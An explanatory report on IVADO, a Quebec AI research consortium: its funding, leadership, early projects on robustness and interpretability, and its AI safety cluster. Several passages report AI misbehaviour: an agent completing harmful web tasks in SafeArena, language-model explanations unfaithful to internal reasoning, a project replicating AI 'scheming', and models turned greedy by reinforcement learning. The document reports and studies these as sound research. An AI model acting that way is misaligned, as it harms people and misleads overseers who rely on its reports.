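# IVADO's funding of research on trustworthy, safe and responsible AI

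## What IVADO is and where its research money comes from

IVADO, the Institut de valorisation des données (Institute for Data Valorization), is a Montreal-based consortium of five Quebec universities that distributes public money for research on artificial intelligence. Université de Montréal leads it. The other members are Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school; HEC Montréal, a business school; McGill University; and Université Laval in Quebec City. Most of IVADO's research money comes from two federal grants. The first, won in 2016, was for data science, and almost none of the projects IVADO funded with it concerned AI safety. The second, won in 2023, is for a program on "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI (R3AI). Since 2024, one of the program's ten research teams has worked on AI safety and alignment. All dollar amounts here are Canadian.

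The three Montreal schools other than McGill founded IVADO in 2016 with business in mind. IVADO's *About us*, an early statement of purpose, lists its goals as building a new economy based on data processing, strengthening ties between industry and universities, and training data scientists. Early corporate members included the power utility Hydro-Québec, the flight-simulator maker CAE and the National Bank of Canada. Université Laval initially joined as an academic partner through its Institute Intelligence and Data, and both Laval and McGill were full partners by the time of the 2023 grant. IVADO's *Research community* now counts nearly 1,500 scientists, 14 academic members and more than twenty other partners.

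IVADO is easy to confuse with Mila and IVADO Labs. Mila is a research institute with its own scientific director and scientific council. It has described itself as the world's largest academic research center in deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. IVADO pays for research at Mila and at other centers; the Zuse Institute Berlin's *ZIB and IVADO form academic partnership* describes IVADO as a framework for six research centers, including Mila. A professor can therefore belong to Mila, draw a salary from Université de Montréal and hold an IVADO grant, all for the same work. IVADO Labs helps companies adopt AI. The Org's *Scientific Advisory Team*, an entry in a business directory, describes advisers there who guide the building of data science and AI products for industry.

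### Who runs it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, was IVADO's scientific director until March 25, 2025. Polytechnique Montréal's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund* (2016) names him as leader of the project behind the 2016 grant, and he later shaped the R3AI program. According to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025), he stepped down to free time for his research on AI security and his work on AI policy around the world. He left the equivalent post at Mila the same month, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025). He stayed at IVADO as a special advisor, kept his seat on its Scientific Committee and continued to co-lead the safety cluster.

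Aaron Courville, Bengio's colleague at Université de Montréal and co-author on the standard textbook *Deep Learning*, took over on an interim basis. On April 30, 2025, IVADO (2025) made him its second scientific director. Several co-directors share the scientific work. In March 2026, Christopher Pal, a Polytechnique professor who works on language models, replaced one of them, Foutse Khomh, on an interim basis.

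The chief executive is a separate post. Gilles Savard of Polytechnique held it from 2016 to 2021, followed by the physicist Luc Vinet. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, a specialist in risk management, now holds it. She was due to start on September 1, 2026, according to CIRANO (2026), the research center she had run until then. She also contributed to the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, according to IVADO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*. Each of the five universities has a seat on the board above the chief executive, which also includes people from companies and government bodies. Marie-Josée Hébert, a vice-rector of Université de Montréal, chairs the board, according to IVADO's *Governance*.

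### The two federal grants

The Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which the federal government created in 2014, makes a few very large grants to universities instead of many small ones to professors. A university applies with a single program in a field where it is already strong. The Government of Canada (2023) puts the fund's spending at about $200 million a year, with a competition every seven years. A secretariat at the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council runs the fund for that council and the two other federal research agencies, one for health and one for natural sciences and engineering.

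For the 2016 awards, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund received letters of intent from 51 institutions and invited 30 of them to write full proposals; 29 did, asking for a total of $2.38 billion. Outside experts and review panels judged scientific merit. A selection board then weighed each proposal's relevance to Canada and interviewed 15 finalists, 13 of which won. In the 2022 competition, 33 institutions sought $3.5 billion, according to the fund's *2022 Competition*, and 11 programs eventually shared $1.4 billion. Federal reviewers approve each program as a whole, not the individual projects within it. At Université de Montréal, IVADO chooses the projects, so it largely decides how much money goes to AI safety.

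The 2016 grant, titled "Data Serving Canadians: Deep Learning and Optimization for the Knowledge Revolution", was worth $93,562,000 over seven years. According to the official summary, the plan was to use machine learning to extract information from massive data sets, and operations research, the mathematics of making the best decision under constraints, to turn that information into decisions. A delivery firm, for instance, might use machine learning to forecast orders and operations research to route its trucks. Neither safety nor fairness appears in the summary. According to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register, the health research agency supplied $28,068,600, which is 30 percent of the total. The register lists that agreement as ending in March 2023, but IVADO could keep paying students from the grant until August 31, 2024.

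On April 28, 2023, the federal minister François-Philippe Champagne announced $124.5 million for R3AI. The abstract in the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *R3AI* gives two reasons why Canada was not getting the full benefit of AI. The first is that current systems are not robust enough in "out-of-distribution" settings, meaning situations unlike the data they learned from. The applicants proposed bringing AI researchers and neuroscientists together to narrow the gap between machine and human intelligence. The second reason is a "misalignment" between how organizations deploy AI and the ethical, social, cultural and legal factors that should govern its use. The applicants promised to address this by developing a science of AI adoption with users, underrepresented groups and Indigenous Peoples.

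The word "misalignment" could mislead a reader who comes to the abstract from AI safety. There it usually means that a system pursues something its makers did not intend. In the R3AI abstract the fault lies with institutions that bring in the technology badly. The priority sectors were new molecules for drugs and materials, environmental emergencies and health systems, with supply chains cutting across all three. Robustness matters a great deal to safety, but nothing in the abstract promised a team on AI safety as such. (The abstract also names IVADO Labs as the leader of R3AI. This is probably a slip, since it goes on to describe a university research institute, and IVADO (2023) names the consortium.)

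Descriptions of the R3AI grant often include a much larger figure, $500 million. At the launch, IVADO said the federal money would be "leveraged" to produce that total over seven years, which means about $375 million would come from other sources. The total was a projection for research, teaching and knowledge transfer across the whole program, from drug discovery to logistics. IVADO does not award that much in grants, and its grants for AI safety are a smaller amount still. The most that any one research cluster can expect in the next round is $1.95 million over three years, or about 0.4 percent of $500 million.

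### How the money reaches researchers

| Award | What it pays | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Team grants (2017 and 2020) | $100,000 to $150,000 a year for two years | Two or more professors from different departments |
| Research clusters | Up to $1.95 million each for 2027–2030 | One to four lead professors at the five universities, with colleagues from elsewhere |
| Exploratory projects | Normally up to $100,000 for one year | Two or more professors, the leader from one of the five universities |
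| Scholarships | For a master's under the 2016 grant, up to $20,000 a year for two years | Students with a supervising professor |
| Postdoctoral funding | $80,000 a year for two years | Recent PhDs with a supervisor at one of the five universities |
| Professorships | Up to $300,000 in start-up support | Universities, on behalf of the people they want to hire |
| Research chairs | No sum announced | Professors at the five universities |

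Team grants, officially "fundamental research projects", were the main award for groups of professors under the 2016 grant. The table gives the terms of the 2020 competition, taken from IVADO's *All you need to know*. IVADO mostly pays for people in training, and at least two-thirds of each team grant's budget had to go to students and postdoctoral researchers. The team leader had to come from one of the three founding schools, or from McGill or the University of Alberta if they were a full member of a research group such as Mila. Four reviewers read each application, small committees of professors ranked them, and the Scientific Committee approved the final list.

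Under R3AI, groups of professors can apply for large awards called clusters or smaller ones called exploratory projects. IVADO (2026) plans to spend up to $20 million on 8 to 12 clusters between 2027 and 2030. According to IVADO, outside experts assess the letters of intent, a joint committee of outsiders and IVADO's scientific leaders considers how each one fits the strategy, and IVADO's leadership decides who may submit a full proposal. Exploratory projects are for ideas that other agencies might find "overly ambitious". IVADO (2024) sets aside $1 million a year for them until 2030, enough for 10 to 20 projects annually, and gives half the marks on a full application to "audacity and innovation". The Scientific Committee makes the final decision. Any subject with a link to R3AI qualifies, so proposals on AI safety compete with proposals on other subjects, such as AI and music.

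The remaining awards go to individuals. Under the 2016 grant, a committee of professors ranked the applicants for master's scholarships, according to IVADO's *All you need to know* for that program. More recently, at least one cluster has offered its own scholarships, for a year at a time. IVADO's *Research Scholarships* (2025) describes those offered by the cluster on ethics, inclusion and Indigenous engagement. IVADO aims to fund 10 postdoctoral researchers a year, and outside researchers rank the candidates before the list goes to the Scientific Committee. A scientific committee also selects the professors. IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025) reported 30 appointments out of more than 40 planned. The chairs are the newest award. IVADO and Quebec's provincial research fund created six in September 2025, and two of them deal with the ethics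 of AI, judging by the descriptions in HEC Montréal's *IVADO announces the creation of six new research chairs in artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Robustness, fairness, interpretability, causal models and alignment

IVADO defines its three adjectives broadly. "Robust" means able to adapt quickly and appropriately to new contexts, "reasoning" means able to understand the world and explain a decision, and "responsible" means ethical and inclusive. In a 2023 talk summarized in IVADO's *Towards a better digital future* (2023), Bengio matched each adjective to a fault of current models: they often fail on unfamiliar data, nobody can see inside them, and they repeat and amplify human biases. Researchers use narrower terms, and the differences are easiest to see in a single example, such as a bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan.

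Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone has chosen them to make it fail. A program that assesses loan applicants is not robust if it learned from ten years of low interest rates and misjudges applicants once rates rise, or if an applicant can get past it by splitting one large debt into three small ones.

Fairness concerns how a system treats different groups of people. The bank's program might predict defaults well overall and still turn down reliable borrowers from one neighborhood more often than equally reliable borrowers from another. Researchers define fairness mathematically in several ways, and a program that meets one definition can violate another.

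Interpretability is the study of why a model gives the outputs it does. The bank could use it to tell a rejected applicant that a missed payment two years ago counted most against her. The bank could also discover that the program relies on postal codes, though it would still have to fix the problem.

A causal model represents what causes what, while an ordinary statistical model represents only what tends to occur together. Suppose a lender's data show that customers with a financial adviser rarely default. If these customers both have advisers and repay their loans because they are rich, hiring an adviser won't make a poor applicant more likely to repay. A correct causal model would predict this, but a model that had learned only the correlation would approve the loan.

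Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its designers and users intend. For example, the bank might want to make loans people can repay, but train the program to bring in as much revenue as possible. The program could then learn to favor customers who will run up late fees. Even if it did this in good times and bad, in every neighborhood, and for reasons any employee could look up, it would not be doing what the bank wanted.

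## Data science grants and the first projects on reliability, 2017 to 2022

With its first federal grant, IVADO paid for 69 team projects, 43 chosen in 2017 and 26 in 2020. Only six tried to make a model robust, interpretable or causal, and none tried to make one fair. The others used data science for tasks such as scheduling airline crews, analyzing collisions at the Large Hadron Collider and predicting how long a transplanted kidney would last. In 2021 IVADO moved to larger programs, including a $1.2 million program on the responsible development of AI.

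### How IVADO scored the applications

The 2020 competition rules, in IVADO's *Fundamental research projects grants* (2017), help explain why there were so few. The program promoted multidisciplinary research in data science, mainly in operations research, machine learning and the decision sciences. Applied projects were welcome if they also made a fundamental contribution to data science.

Half of the score covered the project's relevance to data science, originality, feasibility and budget, and the clarity of the proposal. The other half covered the team, the training it offered and its fit with IVADO's other objectives. Applicants could gain by including researchers from outside Montreal, working with foreign colleagues or making their research environment more inclusive. No criterion concerned the safety of the resulting system, and teams could propose work on reliability but earned no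 extra points for it. Some projects needed ethics approval before IVADO would release the money, but such approval normally protects a study's participants, not the many others a finished system may affect.

### Six projects out of 69

The six projects are all those whose title or abstract includes at least one of these aims for a model: to keep working on unfamiliar data, to treat groups of people fairly, to produce explanations people can follow, or to represent causes.

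| Leader | Year | What the team set out to do | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doina Precup, McGill | 2017 | Learn features of the world that a robot can control one at a time | Causality |
| Adam Oberman, McGill | 2020 | Guarantee that neural networks work on new data | Robustness |
| Julie Hussin, Université de Montréal | 2020 | Explain predictions made from molecular data | Interpretability |
| Julien Cohen-Adad, Polytechnique | 2020 | Analyze medical scans from hospitals whose images look different | Robustness |
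| Nicolas Saunier, Polytechnique | 2020 | Predict travel with models that transfer to other regions and periods | Robustness |
| Léo Raymond-Belzile, HEC Montréal | 2020 | Work out how climate drives extreme floods | Causality |

A stricter reader could exclude three of them. Precup's abstract mentions causal reasoning only as a possible result of good features. Saunier writes in his abstract that machine learning models of transport "often lack robustness", but his main goal was a better forecast. Raymond-Belzile's team wanted a causal model of rivers, which has little to do with AI safety.

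Several other abstracts use words such as "robust" and "fair" in a different sense from research on trustworthy AI. Olivier Bahn's 2017 project on power grids used "robust optimization", which means finding a plan that still works if the forecasts are wrong. Marie-Ève Rancourt's 2020 project on humanitarian supply chains proposed "robust" relief networks and "fair" cost sharing, meaning a fair split of the bill for emergency supplies in the Caribbean. Of the projects omitted here, Sébastien Lemieux's 2017 project on leukemia came closest to qualifying. His team planned to adapt models to gene data from different laboratory technologies, which is a robustness technique, but the aim was to pool small data sets into a larger one.

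IVADO's list gives no individual amounts. At the standard $100,000 to $150,000 a year for two years, the five projects of 2020 would have received between $1 million and $1.5 million in total. IVADO required every team to acknowledge its support when publishing, so the results should be traceable. Of the projects led by Precup, Oberman and Hussin, only Hussin's can be clearly linked to publications.

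### Precup, Pineau and Bengio: learning by acting

Precup, Joelle Pineau and Yoshua Bengio proposed that a machine could discover the separate parts of its surroundings by acting on them. A camera image of a room contains thousands of pixels, but a useful description might be as short as "the lamp is on and the door is closed." A program that learns only to compress images may mix these two facts, so that no single number in its description represents the lamp. But someone in the room can switch off the lamp without moving the door, which is evidence that the two are separate.

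*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), by Valentin Thomas and eight colleagues, including all three grant holders, turns this idea into an algorithm. An encoder compresses an image *s* into a few numbers, or features, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Each feature *f*ₖ has its own policy, a rule for choosing actions, which should change that feature and no other. The authors measured success by "selectivity":

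sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

Here *a* is the action, *s′* is the image after the action, and E is the average over possible results. Suppose an action changes feature *k* by 0.6. If every other feature stays the same, the selectivity is 1. If three other features each change by 0.2, it falls to 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5.

Training alternates between two steps. The program first adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring the rebuilt image closer to the original. Then, for each feature in turn, it adjusts the encoder and that feature's policy to raise selectivity. The training needs no outside reward, such as points in a game.

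The first test used a small square on a grid of 12 by 12 pixels, with four actions that moved it up, down, left or right. Given only the pixels, the program learned features that matched the square's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary autoencoder (the encoder and decoder without the selectivity term) rebuilt the images just as well but did not separate the two positions. The method still worked when the environment ignored up to half of the chosen actions or replaced them with random ones. In a second test, with two handwritten digits that moved independently, selectivity alone was enough to recover all four coordinates, though training took longer.

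These worlds were very simple. The method can separate only what the agent controls, so it would miss the weather or another person. It also works best with a fixed set of objects. If the set changes, the program must record which property belongs to which object, or it may confuse a red circle and a blue square with a red square and a blue circle. The paper does not solve that problem.

*Independently Controllable Factors* also tested a version with a continuous range of possible changes instead of a numbered list of features, but only for single actions. In *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) extended that version to sequences of three actions and showed that their revised objective was a lower bound on a measure of how much the agent's choices cause what happens next. The program could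 predict the result of three moves in a maze, but it often learned only some of the possible changes, and the paper describes the algorithm as "unstable".

Both papers report only simulations, without the robotic wheelchair test at McGill promised in the grant application. Neither paper lists a funder. The idea also probably predates the award, since an early version, *Independently Controllable Features*, came out in March 2017, a month before IVADO put up its web page for the grants. Research toward the same goal is now called causal representation learning, and much of it consists of proofs about when a learner's interventions are enough to reveal hidden causes.

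### Oberman: guarantees for neural networks

Oberman's project is the only one of the 69 with "safety" in its title. He and his colleagues Michael Rabbat, Chris Finlay and Levon Nukbekyan started from the fact that neural networks are "surprisingly brittle" on data unlike their training data. This is a serious problem in medical imaging, where a network may perform well in tests and then fail on a new patient. They planned to prove mathematically how well a network would perform on new data, and to try the method on medical images.

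Oberman and Finlay had already worked on a related problem, adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. Training normally lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, added a penalty for sensitivity to small changes. In a simple form of this technique, the network minimizes

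loss(x) + λ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖²

where the second term measures how steeply the loss rises as the pixels of image *x* change, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the slope is small, and does not itself change abruptly nearby, no small alteration can raise the loss by much. Finlay and Oberman proved bounds of this kind.

The penalty takes a lot of computation to calculate directly, because the program has to differentiate a derivative, so the researchers estimated it by comparing the loss at two nearby points. This let them train a robust network on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, in 33 hours on four consumer-grade graphics cards. The results were competitive with those of adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately altered images, and the training took a fraction of the time. But adversarial training remained the standard defense for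 image classifiers, and much of the research on attacks has since moved to language models, where the attacker changes words instead of pixels.

That paper came out a year before the grant. During the grant, Oberman's group published *FairCal* (2021), on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. When a standard system was set to wrongly match 5 percent of all pairs of different people, it was 15 times as likely to falsely match Black people as white people. FairCal reduced that ratio to 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the best earlier method of the same type. It corrects the system's confidence according to the facial features in the photographs, so it needs neither retraining nor any record of a person's race.

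It is unclear whether IVADO's grant paid for any of this work. If it did, a project on robustness produced a result on fairness, which IVADO had not chosen any project to study. Neither paper contains the guarantee for new data promised in the application.

### Hussin: explaining predictions from DNA

Hussin's team proposed to make "black box" models trained on omics data interpretable. Omics data are very large sets of molecular measurements, such as a person's genetic variants. Doctors have reason to distrust a prediction of disease if nobody can tell which measurements produced it. Hussin had won an IVADO grant in 2017 for deep learning on similar data, but the grant's abstract did not mention interpretability.

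The resulting paper appeared in July 2026, six years after the award, and its acknowledgments give the IVADO grant number. In *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer which of 24 populations a person's ancestors came from. The model used 229,986 SNPs, which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter.

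The dataset had only 2,322 people and 100 times as many SNPs. An ordinary network with just 100 units in its first layer would need to set nearly 23 million weights, and could memorize the training examples. The team used a design called the Diet Network, in which a second network generates these weights based on how common each SNP's variants are in each population. They also hid a random 99.5 percent of the SNPs at each training step, leaving about 1,150 per person, so that the model couldn't depend on a few of them.

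This made the model robust to missing data, which matters because laboratories measure different SNPs. In one set of French Canadian participants, 76 percent of the SNPs were missing, but the predictions barely changed. The model also had higher average precision and recall than two existing methods on the data used for training and testing.

To find out what the model relied on, the team applied four techniques that give each SNP an importance score. They then checked the scores by damaging the data. If a technique is right, scrambling the SNPs it ranks highest should ruin the model's accuracy quickly, and scrambling the lowest-ranked ones should do little harm. The team summarized each test as the area under the accuracy curve, where a larger number means that accuracy held up longer:

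| Order of scrambling | DeepLift | Saliency Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Most important SNPs first | 0.039 | 0.201 |
| Least important SNPs first | 0.877 | 0.653 |
| Random | 0.481 | 0.481 |

DeepLift and two similar techniques clearly outperformed Saliency Maps, the simplest of the four. The ten SNPs with the highest DeepLift scores ranked in the top 7 percent on a standard measure of genetic difference between populations, so the model was probably using real biological signals.

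The scores also showed that the model accumulated evidence for the right answer for most populations, but worked by elimination for four of mixed ancestry, including Puerto Ricans. "Puerto Rican" became a default answer when the evidence was weak. The model often gave it to North Africans, who were absent from the training data, and to people with nearly all their SNPs missing. The same kind of analysis on earlier versions of the model had exposed errors in a widely used genetic data set that standard quality checks had missed, and the team switched to a different one. Interpretability improved reliability here because accuracy figures alone would not have shown where the errors were.

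The model still has no built-in measure of its confidence. The study is also narrower than the proposal, which was to combine several kinds of molecular data and learn more about disease. *Toward trustworthy artificial intelligence in multi-omics*, a 2026 review, still identifies limited transparency as a major barrier to medical use, even for models that predict well.

### Larger programs from 2021

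In June 2021 IVADO tried a different way of choosing research by asking its community to propose themes. An advisory committee led by two directors of Quebec's research funds helped narrow 48 proposals to five. IVADO described the process as "not a competition but a call to the research ecosystem to work together". The selected researchers then developed their programs with IVADO's help. The teams had to spend the budget of about $6 million by the end of August 2024.

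The five themes were supply chains, biodiversity and climate, health data, the discovery of materials and molecules, and human-centered AI. The health program focused on robustness, because an algorithm that learns from one group of patients may fail on another. Michaël Chassé, Nadia Lahrichi and An Tang planned to release an open data set and study ways to prevent such failures.

Human-centered AI came closest to what IVADO would soon call "responsible" AI. HEC Montréal (2022) reported a grant of $1.2 million, a fifth of the total, to Pierre-Majorique Léger and Sylvain Sénécal of Tech3Lab, an HEC Montréal laboratory that studies how people use technology. They planned to follow AI systems from the first design to everyday use and write guidelines for designers. Their premise was that bias, distrust and dissatisfaction discourage people from adopting AI. That gives companies a reason to reduce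 bias, but adoption is a poor test of safety, since people may adopt a system that harms them or others.

IVADO's page for the program lists no guidelines or studies. The resources section has only a notice that resources "will appear here", and the press section has a similar one. Léger and Sénécal may have published results elsewhere.

### Scholarships and postdoctoral awards

Much of IVADO's early money went to individuals. According to its annual report for 2021–22, IVADO had awarded 522 scholarships and grants worth $41 million by March 2022 and funded about 100 postdoctoral researchers. The report names three who became professors in Montreal. Golnoosh Farnadi, who studies fairness in machine learning, joined HEC Montréal. She helped create IVADO's online course on bias and discrimination in AI, which had more than 2,500 registrations in 2021–22. Guillaume Rabusseau and Margarida Carvalho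 joined Université de Montréal. Rabusseau contributed to IVADO's teaching, and Carvalho held one of its chairs in equity, diversity and inclusion.

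## The AI safety and alignment cluster, from 2024

IVADO began working on AI safety as a separate subject in March 2024, when it named the leaders of the ten research teams, or clusters, that carry out the R3AI program. Nothing public before then had indicated that there would be a safety team. When Bengio presented the program in June 2023, he criticized current AI for its opacity, biases and lack of robustness, and IVADO's account of the talk includes nothing about people losing control of AI.

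IVADO (2024) picked 35 co-leaders for the ten clusters after several months of consultation with its member universities and AI researchers. Nine cover neuroscience, machine learning, language processing, responsible governance, ethics and Indigenous engagement, molecules and materials, the environment, health systems, and supply chains. Bengio, Christopher Pal and Dhanya Sridhar lead the tenth, on AI safety and alignment. Sridhar is a computer scientist at Université de Montréal who studies causal models. IVADO lists twelve other professors as members, and all five universities have at least one.

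### Two meanings of "misalignment"

The safety cluster uses "misalignment" in the usual sense of AI safety research, not in the sense of the R3AI grant abstract.

| | R3AI grant abstract | Safety cluster |
|---|---|---|
| What is misaligned | The way organizations deploy AI, with the ethical, social, cultural and legal factors that should govern its use | The behavior of an AI system, with the intentions of its designers |
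| What could go wrong | Canada misses much of the benefit of AI | People suffer harm now, and could lose control of very powerful AI later |
| Proposed remedy | A science of AI adoption, developed with users and affected groups | Better learning algorithms and security protocols |

The abstract and the cluster use "misalignment" for different problems, and solving one does not solve the other. An example in the abstract's sense is a hospital that buys a program that ranks emergency patients exactly as its designers intended, but never checks whether the law allows the program to read the patients' records. An example in the cluster's sense is a program that is trained to shorten waiting times and learns to do so by sending difficult cases elsewhere.

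The cluster's description places misalignment "at the heart of many current harms to humans", especially violations of the rights of marginalized groups. This is true of some harms, but a face recognition system that a government uses to track a minority may work just as its designers intended. The cluster deals with part of that problem separately, as the exploitation of AI by criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states. Aligning AI more closely with these users' wishes would not prevent such misuse and could make it worse.

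In November 2024, IVADO welcomed the new Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Mobilizing for safe AI* (2024). The consortium said there that it had researched AI safety since its own founding and that two of its clusters were devoted to the subject, this one and the one on governance. Dating the research that far back depends on a definition of safety that includes data protection and the reliability of algorithms. Only one of the 69 early team projects had "safety" in its title.

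### Research program and budget

The cluster presented four lines of research, or axes, in IVADO's *R3AI Research Regroupements Forum* (2024), a set of slides from that October. They were to evaluate and reduce the biases and unsafe behavior of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots; to explain the predictions of "black-box" systems; to make LLMs more interpretable by learning symbolic models, which express knowledge in a form people can read, such as rules; and to promote safe behavior when several AI agents interact. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI*, the cluster's 2026 page, has three axes because the cluster merged the two on explanation and symbolic models. The topics barely changed. The page lists 12 current projects:

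| Project | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Evaluating LLM biases | Gauthier Gidel, Aaron Courville |
| Vulnerabilities in web agents | Gidel, Courville, Pal, Siva Reddy |
| Robust autonomous agents | Courville, Pal |
| Faithfulness of LLM self-explanations | Sarath Chandar, Foutse Khomh, Pal |
| Generative models for symbolic models | Christian Gagné, Sridhar, Bengio |
| Efficient posterior inference | Siamak Ravanbakhsh, Bengio |
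| Robust multi-agent learning | Audrey Durand, Sridhar, Courville |
| Visualizing explainability tools for neural networks | Nora Boulahia-Cuppens |
| "Data sensification" for interpretability | Tegan Maharaj |
| Statistical guarantees for interpretable LLM reasoning | Pascal Germain |
| Replication of AI "scheming" | David Krueger |
| Graph-based reasoning for safer AI | Reihaneh Rabbany |

About half of the projects concern interpretability. Krueger's project is on replicating "scheming", in which an AI system appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing a different goal.

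IVADO has not published the cluster's budget for this first phase, which runs from 2024 to 2026 according to IVADO's *R3AI Research Clusters (2027-2030) Call for Proposals Guidelines* (2026). Even at the next phase's ceiling of $1.95 million over three years, an equal split among 12 projects would give each about $54,000 a year, less than IVADO pays a single postdoctoral researcher. Other funders give more to each project. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, announced four alignment projects in February 2026 that will each receive up to $165,000 a year.

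### Web agents and harmful requests

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on websites. *SafeArena* (2025), which Reddy co-wrote, tested whether such agents would carry out harmful tasks. Its 250 harmful tasks, 50 in each of five categories of harm, are set in four realistic web environments. Each has a harmless counterpart, so that researchers can distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that isn't capable of doing it.

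An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 22.8 percent of the harmful tasks and only 34.4 percent of the safe ones. It was therefore about two-thirds as successful at causing harm as at doing ordinary work, and much of the harm was avoided because the agent lacked ability, not because it refused. Today's agents are far more capable than GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so they would complete many more harmful tasks if they were equally unlikely to refuse.

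### Does a model's explanation match its reasoning?

A language model asked to justify an answer will usually produce a plausible explanation. Researchers call the explanation faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the answer. In *NeuroFaith* (2025), Bhan, Vittaut and three colleagues, including Chandar, looked for evidence of faithfulness inside the model.

One of their tests used questions that take two steps. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can go from *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman, and from Bergman to Sweden. After the model answered and explained its answer, a second language model picked out the intermediate step in the explanation, here "Bergman". The researchers then searched for "Bergman" in the first model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while processing the question. They used a tool that translates these numbers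 into words, and counted the explanation as faithful if "Bergman" appeared anywhere in the relevant part of the network.

When an explanation mentions several concepts, its score is the share of them that matter inside the model:

F = (1/p) Σᵢ 1[I(cᵢ) > 0]

Here *p* is the number of concepts, I(*c*ᵢ) measures the importance of concept *c*ᵢ, and the bracket equals 1 if I(*c*ᵢ) is positive and 0 otherwise. An explanation with four concepts, three of which have positive importance, scores 0.75.

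The team tried the two-step questions on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and on a model from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanations faithful when the answer was right | Explanations faithful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
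| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

The correct intermediate step appeared in the hidden states for only 48 to 65 percent of correct answers, so between a third and a half of the explanations for those answers failed the test. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models often took a shortcut, for example by associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. The translation tool may also have missed steps that were there, in which case some of the explanations judged unfaithful were actually faithful.

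The opposite error is also possible, since a model might represent Bergman without using that representation. Sridhar has worked on this general problem. According to Mila's *Dhanya Sridhar*, she co-wrote a position paper arguing that observing a model's internals can establish only associations, and that researchers have to intervene on them to support claims about effects. NeuroFaith's other test includes such an intervention. The models sorted news articles or legal documents into categories, and the researchers gradually erased a concept from the hidden states to see how the probability of the chosen category changed. On news articles that the models sorted correctly, the average score was 54.6 percent for the smallest Gemma, 96.0 percent for the middle one and 74.0 percent for the largest, so explanations from bigger models were not always more faithful.

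Bhan and colleagues also trained a simple detector of unfaithful explanations. Its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, ranged from 61 to 75 out of 100. Pushing the model's hidden states in the direction the detector associated with faithfulness repaired 9 to 11 percent of unfaithful explanations on the two-step questions, which is too few to rely on. The effect may not have been specific to faithfulness, because pushing away from a direction associated with hallucination (making things up) worked almost as well. Another paper listed on Sridhar's Mila page found that steering one feature of a model often disturbs several others.

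*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, partly because it uses a different test, which measures whether a model's explanations help a second model predict the first one's behavior. The explanations helped for every model tested, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the second model's wrong predictions. An explanation could pass this test and fail NeuroFaith's if it described the model's behavior well but got the internal steps wrong. Such an explanation may be good enough for a user who wants to know what a system will do next, but it would not be enough for an investigator looking for a hidden motive.

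*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, an objection that applies to both approaches. One reason is that a model given the same question twice can produce different answers and explanations, so a faithful explanation on one run does not guarantee a faithful one on the next.

### Training agents to cooperate without being exploited

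Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good outcomes. When two programs learn this way together, each for its own reward, both can end up worse off. The classic case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both get less if they betray each other than if they cooperate.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, showed that language models have the same problem. Models from several families started out fairly cooperative in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy. The team, which includes Courville, then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the player could expect on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment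 instead uses

A¹ₜ + βγ Sₜ A²ₜ

where A¹ₜ is the player's own advantage at time *t*, A²ₜ is the other player's, and Sₜ is a running total of the player's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most. The constant β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards.

Suppose βγ is 0.5 and a generous action takes 1 point from the player and gives the other player 3. If the player has been doing well and S is 2, the sum is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and training makes generosity more likely. If the player has been doing badly and S is −2, the sum is −4, and training makes generosity less likely. The player learns something close to tit for tat, cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who don't.

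The hardest test was a new game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie, and then they both state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and the loser asks for nothing, the winner gets 100 points and the average rises to 50. The hands change every round, so both players gain from honesty in the long run.

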